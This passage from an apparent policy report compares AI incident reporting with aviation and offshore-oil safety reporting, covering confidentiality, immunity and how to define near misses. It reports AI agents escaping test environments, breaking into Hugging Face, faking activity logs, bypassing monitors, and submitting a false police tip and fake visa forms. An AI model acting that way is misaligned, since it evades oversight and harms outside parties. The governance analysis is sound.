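In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, proposed a similar arrangement for pilots. ASRS reports would stay secret, but the FAA would stop waiving penalties, as it then did for everyone involved in a reported event. According to Eisenbraun, Bond complained that the waiver had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324. Bond also said that at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

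Groups representing pilots and controllers replied that such abuse was rare. They also pointed to the FAA's 1968–1971 programme on near collisions, in which reports fell sharply after the FAA withdrew immunity. They had an obvious interest in keeping the waiver, but Bond also failed to persuade the chairman of the congressional subcommittee that oversaw the FAA. As a compromise, the FAA kept the waiver but limited it to the person who filed the report, and only if that person had no earlier violation since the programme began. The five-year limit is a later, milder version of the condition on earlier violations.

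The dispute suggests that secrecy alone may not reassure people who could lose their licences. Companies may think differently, since they have lawyers to judge the risk and can afford a fine.

### From aviation to AI

Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed in 2023 to use aviation as a guide for reporting AI near misses. He argues that existing AI incident catalogues do nothing to prevent incidents because they rely on media reports. Near misses rarely make the news, but they can show how someone stopped a serious incident in time. Shrishak wants AI developers, designers and deployers to have incentives to share such cases through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system.

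Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They did not include offshore oil and gas. They distinguished between safety learning, which means finding out how to prevent future harm, and accountability, which means making companies answer for past harm. They found that systems serving both goals are "rare in practice" because the goals call for opposite designs. Companies will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them, but without the power to fine, an agency has trouble holding companies to account.

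Wei and Heim therefore suggest that a government with both goals may need more than one system. In the longer 2025 version of their paper, they give the example of an aviation-style system like Shrishak's for learning, and a separate one in which citizens' reports could lead to regulatory audits.

Their finding describes how governments have usually built these systems, and they chose the examples deliberately, so it does not prove that a combined system must fail. Some existing systems already combine features that are usually separate. In the nine industries, mandatory reports from companies usually go to a regulator, but offshore operators must by law report equipment failures to BTS. *Beyond Predictable Paths* cites European aviation, where Regulation 376/2014 combines mandatory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment and the removal of identities. A legal duty to report can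 therefore coexist with protection for the reporter, but it is harder to promise that protection and also use the same report to punish.

Wei and Heim call ASRS the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting but doubt that it would suit AI. A railway version, also run by NASA, attracted only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. The FAA runs some of its other voluntary programmes with trade unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. If an AI regulator tried to cooperate with developers as closely as the FAA does with airlines, it might also look like regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

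In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance has more than 120 member organisations, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presents the exchange as a way to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. Under the draft, members would have four business days to report an incident, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Accascina objects in his CircleID essay that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, because the participating organisations would run the exchange and governments could only observe. He wants reports to stay confidential but the lessons to be public by default, and he would not let the company involved decide alone whether publication is safe.

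### Immunity for very large companies

The comparison with aviation is weakest on immunity. A pilot who mishears a radio call has made an honest mistake, which fines would do little to prevent, and his own life is at stake. A developer that runs an agent without enough monitoring may have chosen to save time or money, and the threat of a fine can change that choice before other people suffer the consequences.

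The FAA's conditions would also be hard to apply to a developer. It isn't clear whether an agent's action would count as inadvertent if it surprised everyone at the company but managers had knowingly accepted weak controls. A rule requiring five years without a violation might exclude a large company after its first mistake. Without such a rule, the company could claim immunity repeatedly, which was part of Bond's objection.

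Immunity may also give a developer less reason to report than it gives a pilot. In a comment on Accascina's essay, Justin Philip Flores pointed out that air traffic controllers can see what a plane is doing without a report. A pilot who breaks a rule may therefore expect to be caught, and filing with NASA protects him if he is. An AI developer whose agent misbehaves inside its own systems may face little risk of discovery, so a promise of leniency is worth less to it. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's containment failures. Accascina agreed that this was a good point but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record.

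*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests rewarding companies that disclose near misses with liability protection or "good faith" credits with regulators. Credits would be more modest, because a regulator could take a company's openness into account without giving up its power to punish.

Confidential reporting does not require corporate immunity. SafeOCS operates without it, and the FAA took a similar approach in October 2026 for safety information that aviation organisations volunteer through a joint government and industry group. AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* describes an order that generally exempts this information from public records requests, with exceptions for possible crimes, deliberate falsification and reckless conduct. The order protects the information from publication, but the FAA still sees it.

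Governments could still pursue accountability if harmful incidents and near misses were reported through separate systems. Developers would report harmful incidents to an authority under their own names and send near misses to a neutral steward. Wei and Heim report a consensus among researchers that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, since it caused no harm. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, similarly separates continuous sharing for "collective learning and prevention" from formal notification to a government body. *Beyond Training* (2026) also argues for independent investigators. It draws on work by Chatzipanagiotis, who wants the EU to separate AI incident reporting from liability as aviation does, and warns that companies may suppress reports, or regulators politicise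 them, if the same bodies play several roles.

As with ASRS and SafeOCS, filing with the steward would not cancel any other legal duty to report. But an AI regulator would need its own ways to find unreported events, such as inspections, audits or protected whistleblowers. If it relied only on what developers chose to tell it, a company could send an embarrassing failure to the steward as a near miss and expect the regulator never to hear of it.

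## The case for reporting to authorities that can act

The people who most need to know about an AI failure may work outside the company that caused it. In July 2026 a model that Anthropic was testing sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected the tip in late September and in early October told the police, who criticised the delay. If Anthropic had reported the tip only to a body like BTS, that body would have needed Anthropic's consent to tell the police whose model had sent it.

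### What outsiders need to know

An industry-wide count of incidents, published months later, would not help the people dealing with a particular one. Police who receive a false tip need to know which tip was false so they can stop following it up. A company whose systems an agent has entered needs to know how the agent got in and what it took.

People who want compensation face a further problem, because CIPSEA prevents them from obtaining BTS's copy of a report. They can still sue the company and ask a court for the company's own records, but first they have to find out which company it was. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI said five days later that the agents were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the law may not have required OpenAI to disclose this.

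After Anthropic's disclosures in October, Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, demanded immediate and full openness with the public and everyone affected. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, a Polish news report, adds that the task force expected companies to make amends to those they had harmed and to cooperate with law enforcement. A steward that may use reports only for statistics could not make a company do any of this.

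Openness can also improve the analysis. Arnold and Llerena point out that after the July breach, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors publicly asked many of the questions that an investigator would need to answer. Some details are too dangerous to publish, however. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident*, a forum post from 2026, proposes that if details could help someone repeat an attack, only people who need them for their work should receive them. It also proposes that secrecy be justified by a specific risk and reviewed later. CIPSEA keeps every report secret without requiring anyone to show that disclosure would be dangerous.

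A steward could not make a company fix a problem, even if it knew exactly what had gone wrong. BTS cannot demand logs or order a company to stop a test. Arnold and Llerena think authorities will often learn what to ask only after a serious event, and will then need investigative powers. In the July case, authorities would want to know whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents, how long it took to detect this one, and what safeguards it would add before restarting. A company might not volunteer the answers. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports stay with an agency that has little authority, society takes on the burden of reporting but loses most of the benefit.

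### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, Zaheed Kara of GovAI, an AI governance think tank, recommended seven changes to the reporting laws of US states and the EU.

Kara would start by making near misses reportable by law. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate an event before it can tell whether the event meets California's test of deception and increased catastrophic risk, when the report is supposed to start that investigation. They would look for simpler signs, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in biology or hacking, or a security failure.

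Reporting would also cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers are usually the first to use their own models, as Arnold and Llerena note. Internal models are often more capable than public ones and may have fewer safeguards. In the July evaluation, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

Kara wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Some of the 2026 incidents led to voluntary investigations of this kind, which found concrete lessons but were too limited to answer important questions. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to do this work. The agency would look for the root cause of a significant incident and recommend safety measures.

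An investigator first has to know whose agent was involved, so Kara recommends more reliable attribution (tracing an agent's actions to the people or company behind it). The law should also specify what data developers must preserve. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes rely largely on public data, which leave out an agent's browser history and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If a developer had deleted these, an investigator might never learn why the agent acted as it did. A duty to keep them would also make it harder for companies to protect themselves from lawsuits by keeping fewer records.

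Kara proposes piloting safe harbours to encourage candid and early reports. A safe harbour is a legal promise that, within set limits, the authorities will not use a good-faith report to punish the reporter. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal from the think tank IAPS, also recommended safe harbours from liability. As a financial incentive, it suggested that developers pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith.

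Kara's last recommendation would require developers to plan how to fix a reported failure. Someone would check that they had carried out the plan, and the rest of the industry would learn the lessons. BTS can publish lessons, but it has no power to check repairs.

Kara combines a legal duty to report with some protection for companies that do. Unlike BTS's confidentiality, a safe harbour would let the regulator read the report with the company's name on it. This would require more trust from the company, but victims would have an authority that knows what happened.

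A bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026 would make reporting a legal duty, but with less protection. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, companies would have to report dangerous activity to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovering it. In the most serious cases, such as evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously, Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders. The bill encourages good-faith reporting by letting companies file an initial report and complete it later, but Commerce could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies where appropriate.

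### A regime for national-security threats

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, would give the authorities wider powers. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) describes a government agency that could investigate a developer and then order every relevant developer to change its practices.

Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not threaten national security. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, even if it caused no harm. For example, a developer that had claimed nobody could jailbreak its safeguards would have to report it if someone did. The offshore equipment rules also rely on a written standard.

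Ortega illustrates the process with an imaginary attack on an electricity grid. Someone uses a model to write deceptive emails to the grid's employees, apparently to take the grid down. The developer phones the agency six hours after discovering this, within the 24-hour limit. The agency warns the grid company and passes the attacker's details to law enforcement. Twenty days later it opens an investigation, obtains the full log of the attacker's requests and the model's reasoning, and identifies the jailbreak. It then orders developers to test their models against similar jailbreaks before release. BTS could have warned the grid company with the developer's consent, but it could not have demanded the logs or ordered the tests.

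Ortega justifies each part of the regime by comparison with industries where an accident could kill thousands of people. The examples come from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the FAA, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Federal Select Agent Program, which oversees work with dangerous organisms.

| Part of the regime | Nuclear power | Aviation | Life sciences |
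|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of events without harm | A plant reported in 2024 that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours | Pilots' employers report in-flight fires even if nobody is hurt | Laboratories report any escape of an organism from containment |
| Deadline for first notice | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity | Immediately | 24 hours |
| Power to investigate | NRC investigators interview staff and read operating logs | The NTSB has full access to flight and maintenance records | The Federal Select Agent Program can enter laboratories without warning |
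| Changes after an incident | New fire safety rules after the 1975 Browns Ferry fire; resident inspectors after Three Mile Island | The FAA required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 | Ortega gives no example |

These industries are evidence that governments can impose such duties, but not of how many accidents the duties prevented. Similar worst cases are also a weak reason to expect the same rules to work for software. Ortega would combine the powers to investigate and to issue rules, which aviation separates. The NTSB investigates crashes but cannot issue rules, while the FAA can. In nuclear power, the NRC does both. Supporters of confidential reporting also cite aviation, but they usually mean ASRS, which handles a different kind of report from the NTSB.

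The proposal also has gaps. It covers models only after their public release, so it would have missed the July attack, although Ortega notes that developers could write national security cases earlier. Developers would have a reason to claim as little as possible in these cases, because events can weaken only the claims they make. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each case and insist on certain basic claims. The agency would still need a standard of evidence for deciding when an event had weakened a claim, which Ortega leaves to later research.

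### Candour and staff

An agency with the power to punish may receive less useful reports, because candour can expose a company to fines and lawsuits. A legal duty can make a company file a report, but its lawyers will probably keep it as short as the law allows.

The present mix of narrow duties and voluntary disclosure has a similar problem. Companies that volunteer details face more scrutiny than those that stay quiet, as Arnold and Llerena point out, and requiring all companies to report would reduce that difference. But a badly designed duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. If they must report only what a risk assessment finds, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, they can avoid reporting by assessing less. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements and let companies anonymise and aggregate reports, so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. This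 makes their proposal somewhat more like SafeOCS.

The agency also needs people who can understand the reports. Arnold and Llerena expect US states to lack the resources and expertise for many national-security questions, and think governments will need more staff and probably outside auditors. Ortega does not address whether a government agency would have the technical skill to run the proposed investigations. GovAI's recommendations would increase the workload by extending reporting to near misses and events inside companies. Arnold and Llerena would limit the burden by accepting periodic reports for less urgent events, and by letting a company send a simple notice first if a full report would distract it from containing the damage. Even an agency that fell behind could discourage companies from being candid, since they would know it might later use their reports against them.

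### What BSEE can do without SafeOCS

Offshore companies can report confidentially to BTS, but they must also report certain incidents to BSEE. Under 30 CFR 250.188, an operator must tell BSEE immediately about every death, fire, explosion and loss of well control, and about anything that damages or disables a safety system. Within 15 days, it must also send a written report that identifies the operator, any contractor involved and the facility. Some less serious events, such as an injury that keeps someone off work for a day, require only the written report.

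BSEE receives some near-miss reports this way. BSEE's *Incident and Spill Reports* (2019), a notice to operators, counts dropped loads as crane incidents, so an operator must tell BSEE if a load falls onto an empty deck, even if nobody is hurt and whether or not it also reports the event to SafeOCS. The notice has different rules for a kick, which occurs when fluid from the surrounding rock enters the well. If the crew controls the kick with the blowout preventer, the operator normally records it in a routine activity report. In the Arctic, however, the operator must immediately report any unexpected kick that could lead to a loss of well control.

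BSEE can then investigate the incident itself. It typically convenes a panel after a death, a serious injury or significant pollution, according to BSEE's *Offshore Incident Investigations*. The panel's chair can subpoena witnesses and documents, and BSEE publishes a report on the causes and how to prevent a recurrence. Injured workers and bereaved families can read the report, whereas SafeOCS would show them only totals.

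BSEE's *National Investigations Program* says that allegations and newly discovered violations can prompt an investigation, as can a company's own report. Anyone may report a hazard to BSEE without knowing whether it breaks a rule. When BSEE looks into a possible violation, it can require the company to preserve evidence.

The regulations describe BSEE's incident investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties", but Liskow, a law firm, notes that these investigations may lead to notices of noncompliance, orders to correct the problem and civil penalties. The regulations listed in Counsel Stack's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* also let BSEE officials direct a company to suspend operations.

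SafeOCS collects much of what falls outside these rules. BSEE's *Fact Sheet SafeOCS Confidential Reporting System* explains that many near misses are too minor for BSEE's reporting requirements. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) still requires operators to investigate any incident that their managers or BSEE believe could have had serious consequences. According to SafeOCS, however, operators typically don't have to send BSEE the results or share them with anyone else. They can send this information to SafeOCS voluntarily.

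BSEE can accept SafeOCS's secrecy more easily because it has its own reports and investigations. Frontier AI developers have no federal regulator with comparable powers. If the United States set up only a confidential steward for AI, companies could safely report near misses, but no federal agency would have BSEE's power to demand urgent notice, investigate the cause and order a fix.

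## What would count as a near miss in AI

A developer has to recognise a near miss before it can report one. Offshore, a written standard is often enough to tell whether an event counts. AI developers have few such standards, and researchers and governments define near misses differently, so the same event can count under one definition but not another.

### Valves and judgement calls

A valve's functional specification might set how fast it must close and how much it may leak. If the valve closes too slowly, it has failed, and the operator must report the failure even if no oil escaped. It is also fairly clear whether a physical barrier worked in use, because a blowout preventer either seals the well or doesn't. Engineers from rival companies would usually agree on whether either device had failed. They wouldn't need to know the cause, since a valve damaged by sabotage would still fall short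 of its specification.

Offshore near misses that don't involve equipment are harder to judge. BTS's definition depends on whether luck prevented a loss, and people can disagree about what would otherwise have happened. If a worker slips on a wet stair and catches the rail, one company may log a near miss and another may log nothing. SafeOCS allows such differences. In its pilot, each company agreed with BTS on the kinds of event it would submit. BTS's codebook makes the submitted entries comparable, but it can't recover an event that a company never logged. AI developers would therefore be copying a system that has only partly solved this problem.

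Nobody can list in advance everything an AI model should and shouldn't do, so it has no specification like a valve's. An operator can still write down the limits of a particular task, such as which websites an agent may visit. According to The National Law Review, the federal key practices of October 2026 recommend that developers define each agent's intended security boundary and scope of action. A reviewer could then compare the agent's logs with those limits, much as an engineer checks a valve against its specification. But the developer sets the limits itself, and looser limits would give it fewer violations to report.

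### Harm, control and catastrophe

Wei and Heim define near misses by harm. They trace a failure through four stages:

- A hazard is a flaw in the system, such as a model's tendency to work around obstacles.
- A situation arises when the flawed system meets the outside world, for example when someone connects the model to the internet.
- A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not.
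- A harm event is one that did.

Wei and Heim call the first two stages issues and the last two incidents. Harm can affect people, property, the environment, infrastructure, legal rights or the public interest. BTS counts near misses from an earlier stage, because its definition includes dangerous conditions as well as events. BTS could count a corroded handrail that nobody has touched as a near miss, but Wei and Heim would call it only a situation.

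Wei and Heim say that their definition is a working one and may not be ready to apply as it stands. The words "could have" are hard to apply because almost any odd action by an agent could have harmed someone if enough other circumstances had been different.

The federal key practices instead define near misses in terms of control. An agent causes a control incident if it significantly oversteps its operator's limits without instruction, and a near miss if it creates a foreseeable risk of doing so. The limits may be "explicit or implicit", so an agent can break one that nobody wrote down. The agencies' examples include moving physical equipment without authorisation, contacting outsiders, making unauthorised payments and exploiting a weakness that human error introduced. Looking for a way out of a test environment and finding none could count as a near miss, while getting out could count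 as an incident even if the agent does nothing outside.

An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it, whether through a prompt injection (a command hidden in material the agent reads) or a backdoor (which makes a model misbehave on cue). Hoefer distinguishes these cases, in which someone is trying to make the system misbehave, from control incidents, in which nobody told it to.

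TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. Mitiga has a commercial interest, but the objection is reasonable, because a business loses the same files whether an agent deletes them on its own or on an attacker's orders. The exclusion helps people who study how models behave by themselves, but it would leave gaps in a record of how safeguards fail. NIST may fill some of these gaps later. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says the agency is considering guidance in two parts, one on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

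It can also be hard to tell whether an action was uninstructed when the instructions rested on a mistake. TechRadar describes Anthropic tests in which models were told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the machines connected to the internet. An operator who tells an agent to attack a simulated target hasn't told it to attack a real company, but the two tasks may look the same to the agent. The agencies' example about human error suggests that they would count at least some of these cases.

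Under California's SB 53, a critical safety incident must involve actual harm unless a model deceives its developer. Even then, the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show an increased risk of catastrophe. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee notes that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count towards the $1 billion in property damage that would make an event catastrophic. Lawmakers chose this high threshold deliberately. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a state department must review the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the Act covers every year from January 2027, but it need not review what counts as a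 critical safety incident.

### Five events

#### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit software flaws. The agents got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they were active for about two and a half days. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarises Hugging Face's reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents were looking for test material and solutions that the platform might hold. The company said the agents reached five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests, and affected no other customer-facing models or datasets.

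METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated from OpenAI's side. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that around 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

This would be a harm event under Wei and Heim's definition, since another company suffered a break-in. It also fits the federal definition of a control incident. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

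LawAI, a legal research institute, rules out the three categories that require harm and finds it unclear whether the breach fits the fourth. The faked logs look like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The exclusion for evaluations might not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking, not deception. It is harder to tell whether the breach demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. Access to five datasets is far less serious than 50 casualties, although agents with the same skills could do more damage in a hospital or a power grid.

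#### The Medicare portal

TechRadar reports that agents reached several outside systems, including the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance payments. It also reports that OpenAI later notified Australia. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also cites incidents involving Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK.

The classification depends on what the agent did there. If it only opened pages that any visitor can see, it probably could not have harmed anyone, and the action was probably not "significant" in the federal sense. If it read or changed patients' records, the incident would be a harm event under Wei and Heim's definition, because privacy is a legal right, but it would probably still not meet California's threshold.

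#### The visa applications

The State Department processed none of the 20 visa applications submitted by Anthropic's model because all were incomplete, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The applications count as a near miss by Wei and Heim's definition, since complete forms might have wasted officials' time or put false information into government records. Hoefer thinks the case looks very much like a federal control incident.

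He assumes that the visa forms came from the test in which a practice form failed to load. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), an opinion article, points out that Anthropic described that test without naming the agency, while the visa figures came separately from the State Department. If the applications came from a different test, someone would have to check the model's instructions in that test before calling its actions uninstructed.

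#### The false police tip

On 18 July another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, came across a website with a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It filled in the form, claiming to remember someone who matched the description, but left the name and contact fields empty. PJ Media says a spam filter caught the tip before homicide investigators saw it.

This is a clear near miss by Wei and Heim's definition. A false lead could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person. Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but neither Wei and Heim's definition nor the federal one depends on intent. Unauthorised contact with outsiders is one of the agencies' examples, so the tip was probably a control incident. Someone could still argue that one blocked web form was not "significant".

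#### An escape attempt in a deliberate test

Suppose a developer gives an agent an ordinary task but leaves what looks like an unguarded way out of the test environment. The agent takes it and enters a second closed environment, where testers observe what it does.

Nobody outside was in danger, so Wei and Heim's definition would treat the agent's tendency to escape as a hazard. BTS might be more interested, since a weakness that testers find before it hurts anyone resembles the corroded handrail. Under the federal definitions, the answer depends on the test's setup. If the testers told the agent to escape, it was following instructions. If they only gave it the opportunity, it acted without instructions, but the control it got past was a decoy. The attempt would be a near miss only if it also put a real control at risk. California excludes deceptive behaviour that an evaluation was designed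 to elicit.

A blanket exclusion for tests would go too far, however, because the Hugging Face breach also began in one.

#### The definitions compared

| Event | Wei and Heim | Federal key practices | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Harm event | Control incident | Below the threshold, according to a state official |
| An agent reaches the Medicare portal | Near miss, or harm event if it exposed or changed records | Control incident if the action was significant | Probably not reportable |
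| Anthropic's model submits visa forms | Near miss | Control incident, if the action was uninstructed | Not reportable |
| Anthropic's model sends a false tip | Near miss | Probably a control incident | Not reportable |
| An agent tries to escape in a deliberate test | Hazard | Neither if instructed; near-miss if it put a real control at risk | Excluded if the test was designed to elicit such behaviour |

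Only California's answer on Hugging Face comes from an official. The others are inferences from the published facts, and an investigator with the full logs might reach different conclusions.

The visa forms and the police tip are near misses if the test is harm, but incidents if the test is control. A steward that added up every developer's "near misses" would therefore be counting different things. The federal approach is closer to the offshore equipment rules, because staff can compare what an agent did with a limit its operator had set, without having to imagine what might have happened next. Probably none of the five events would reach California's threshold, so it would leave a steward with almost nothing to analyse.

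### Tens of thousands of cases

A wider definition could produce more reports than anyone can read. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models had bypassed monitors and safeguards, according to an Axios report cited by Mother Jones. The companies encourage this behaviour in internal safety tests, so many of the cases may resemble the deliberate escape test. Axios's sources said most of the cases were not known to have caused tangible harm.

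As a rough comparison, NASA's aviation reporting system, in which people write each report themselves, has received two million reports since 1976, about 40,000 a year for the whole of US aviation. Two AI developers might match that yearly number from a single review, because a developer can search its records automatically and flag thousands of cases that no person has yet examined.

Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and related incidents. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told officials its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. By then OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, according to the complaint. No court has tested these claims yet, and IBTimes UK cautions that the larger figure does not mean 80 successful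 attacks. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. A TechRadar writer counts roughly 30 disclosed cases from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, but estimates the real number at more than 80.

These figures can't be compared without knowing how each source defined a case. The Hugging Face breach was one attack, but it involved about 700 agents and thousands of actions. The 20 visa forms could be 20 events or one failure repeated 20 times. BTS merges duplicate reports of the same dropped load, and an AI steward would need a similar rule for repeated runs of the same test. Otherwise, a developer that ran a revealing test a thousand times would look far more dangerous than one that ran it once. Deliberate tests would also need their own label, so that developers don't look worse for testing more thoroughly.

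### What to send

The easiest filter would keep only cases in which an agent reached an outside party. About half of the disclosed cases in TechRadar's count would pass, as would the first four events in the table. The outside party's records can often confirm what happened. But this filter would miss failures inside a developer's systems, including incidents that California's complaint describes in OpenAI's research infrastructure. It would also miss cases in which only luck kept the agent from reaching anyone outside, which near-miss reporting is meant to catch before the same flaw causes harm. If the model that submitted a real government form had been running on a computer without internet access, nobody outside would have noticed, but the model would have had the same flaw.

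A developer could instead count the safeguards that were still working and report any case in which no more than one remained. This would include cases where an agent got past every barrier around its test except the last. The key practices offer a starting list of safeguards, because they call for monitoring the model, the software that runs it, the host computer and the network. But the count could be misleading if one configuration error can disable several safeguards at once.

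It can also be hard to say whether a safeguard worked. According to the complaint, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. In the Philadelphia case, the last safeguard was the receiving website's spam filter, which was not Anthropic's. Counting safeguards would also miss new kinds of behaviour that several barriers still contained. For example, if agents began leaving one another secret messages inside a secure test, other developers would want to know before any barrier failed.

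A third approach is to ask how serious the event could have become. OpenAI proposed something similar for California after the July breach. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request that the law require monitoring for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The same wording could also serve as a reporting threshold. Because of the word "could", it would cover failed break-ins. It would probably exclude the visa forms and the police tip, since the models used public forms.

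Anthropic's review shows what a severity filter can miss. PJ Media quotes the company as saying that it first looked for cases as serious as the hacking incidents it had disclosed over the summer, and found none. It then widened the search to less severe cases in which models had interacted with real websites in unintended ways. If it had stopped after the first search, it might never have found that its models were submitting test material to real organisations. Each submission had little effect, but the pattern is worth knowing about, particularly because one of the forms concerned a murder.

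A steward could combine these filters. Developers would send a full report whenever an agent reached an outside party without permission, only one safeguard remained, or the event could have caused serious harm. They would send only counts of everything else, grouped by type. The steward could ask for details of a random sample of the counted cases to check whether the filters were discarding anything important.

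## Whether legal duties and confidentiality bring in reports

BTS promises the same secrecy to companies that must report equipment failures and to companies that volunteer near misses, but voluntary reporting has attracted far fewer companies. This suggests that secrecy alone isn't enough to make companies report, although the legal duty hasn't brought in reports of every failure either.

### Reports that the law requires

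The duty to report failures of well control equipment took effect in July 2016. In the rest of that year, 14 of the 20 active operators reported 821 failures, according to Safety+Health's *Annual report details offshore drilling equipment failures, calls for data sharing*. The figures for later years come from BTS's *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023). A BOP day is roughly a day when a rig's well control equipment was in use, in maintenance or under test, and so could have failed.

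| Year | Operators that reported | Rigs with reported failures | Failures | Failures per 1,000 BOP days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, second half | 14 of 20 | Not given | 821 | Not given |
| 2017 | 18 of 28 | 48 of 60 | 1,431 | 81.9 |
| 2018 | 14 of 30 | 40 of 60 | 1,197 | 65.1 |
| 2019 | 13 of 29 | 36 of 63 | 995 | 54.4 |
| 2020 | 14 of 27 | 32 of 50 | 664 | 47.2 |
| 2021 | 12 of 21 | 26 of 38 | 418 | 31.5 |
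| 2022 | 14 of 24 | 30 of 44 | 520 | 32.7 |
| 2023 | 9 of 22 | 28 of 43 | 337 | 20.6 |

BTS revises its counts for earlier years as more information arrives. It first counted 1,129 failures for 2017, from 18 of 25 operators and 45 of 59 rigs, according to SafeOCS's *Latest Updates* (2026). Its later total for that year is 27 per cent higher.

Reported failures fell by three quarters relative to activity between 2017 and 2023. BTS thinks this reflects better performance overall, since subsea equipment saw more activity in 2023 than in any earlier year in the table. But companies may also have become less diligent about reporting.

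Stack pulls give some reason to suspect that equipment failures are going unreported. In an unplanned stack pull, a failure forces the crew to take the main assembly of the blowout preventer off the well, which is hard to overlook. Rigs with subsea preventers had nine stack pulls in 2017 and seven in 2023, while their reported failures of all kinds fell from 1,321 to 281. If the equipment had become more than four times as reliable, one might expect a larger drop in stack pulls. But these numbers of stack pulls are small, and the 2017 figure may be too low because BTS only began looking for unreported stack pulls in 2019.

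### Operators that report nothing

An operator that files no reports may have had no failures, for example if it drilled one short well with a surface blowout preventer (BOP). Of the 43 operators active between 2017 and 2023, 20 never reported a failure, but together they accounted for less than 6 per cent of BOP days. Surface BOPs, which sit above the water, have fewer parts than subsea ones, and companies report about 12 failures per 1,000 BOP days for them, compared with 66 for subsea systems.

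It is less likely that all 20 had nothing to report. At the average rate for surface preventers, they would have had nearly 80 failures between them. Some of these may have been found onshore, in the workshops of companies that rent out the equipment. BTS says such failures are less likely to reach SafeOCS if the operator has stopped renting the equipment by the time they are found.

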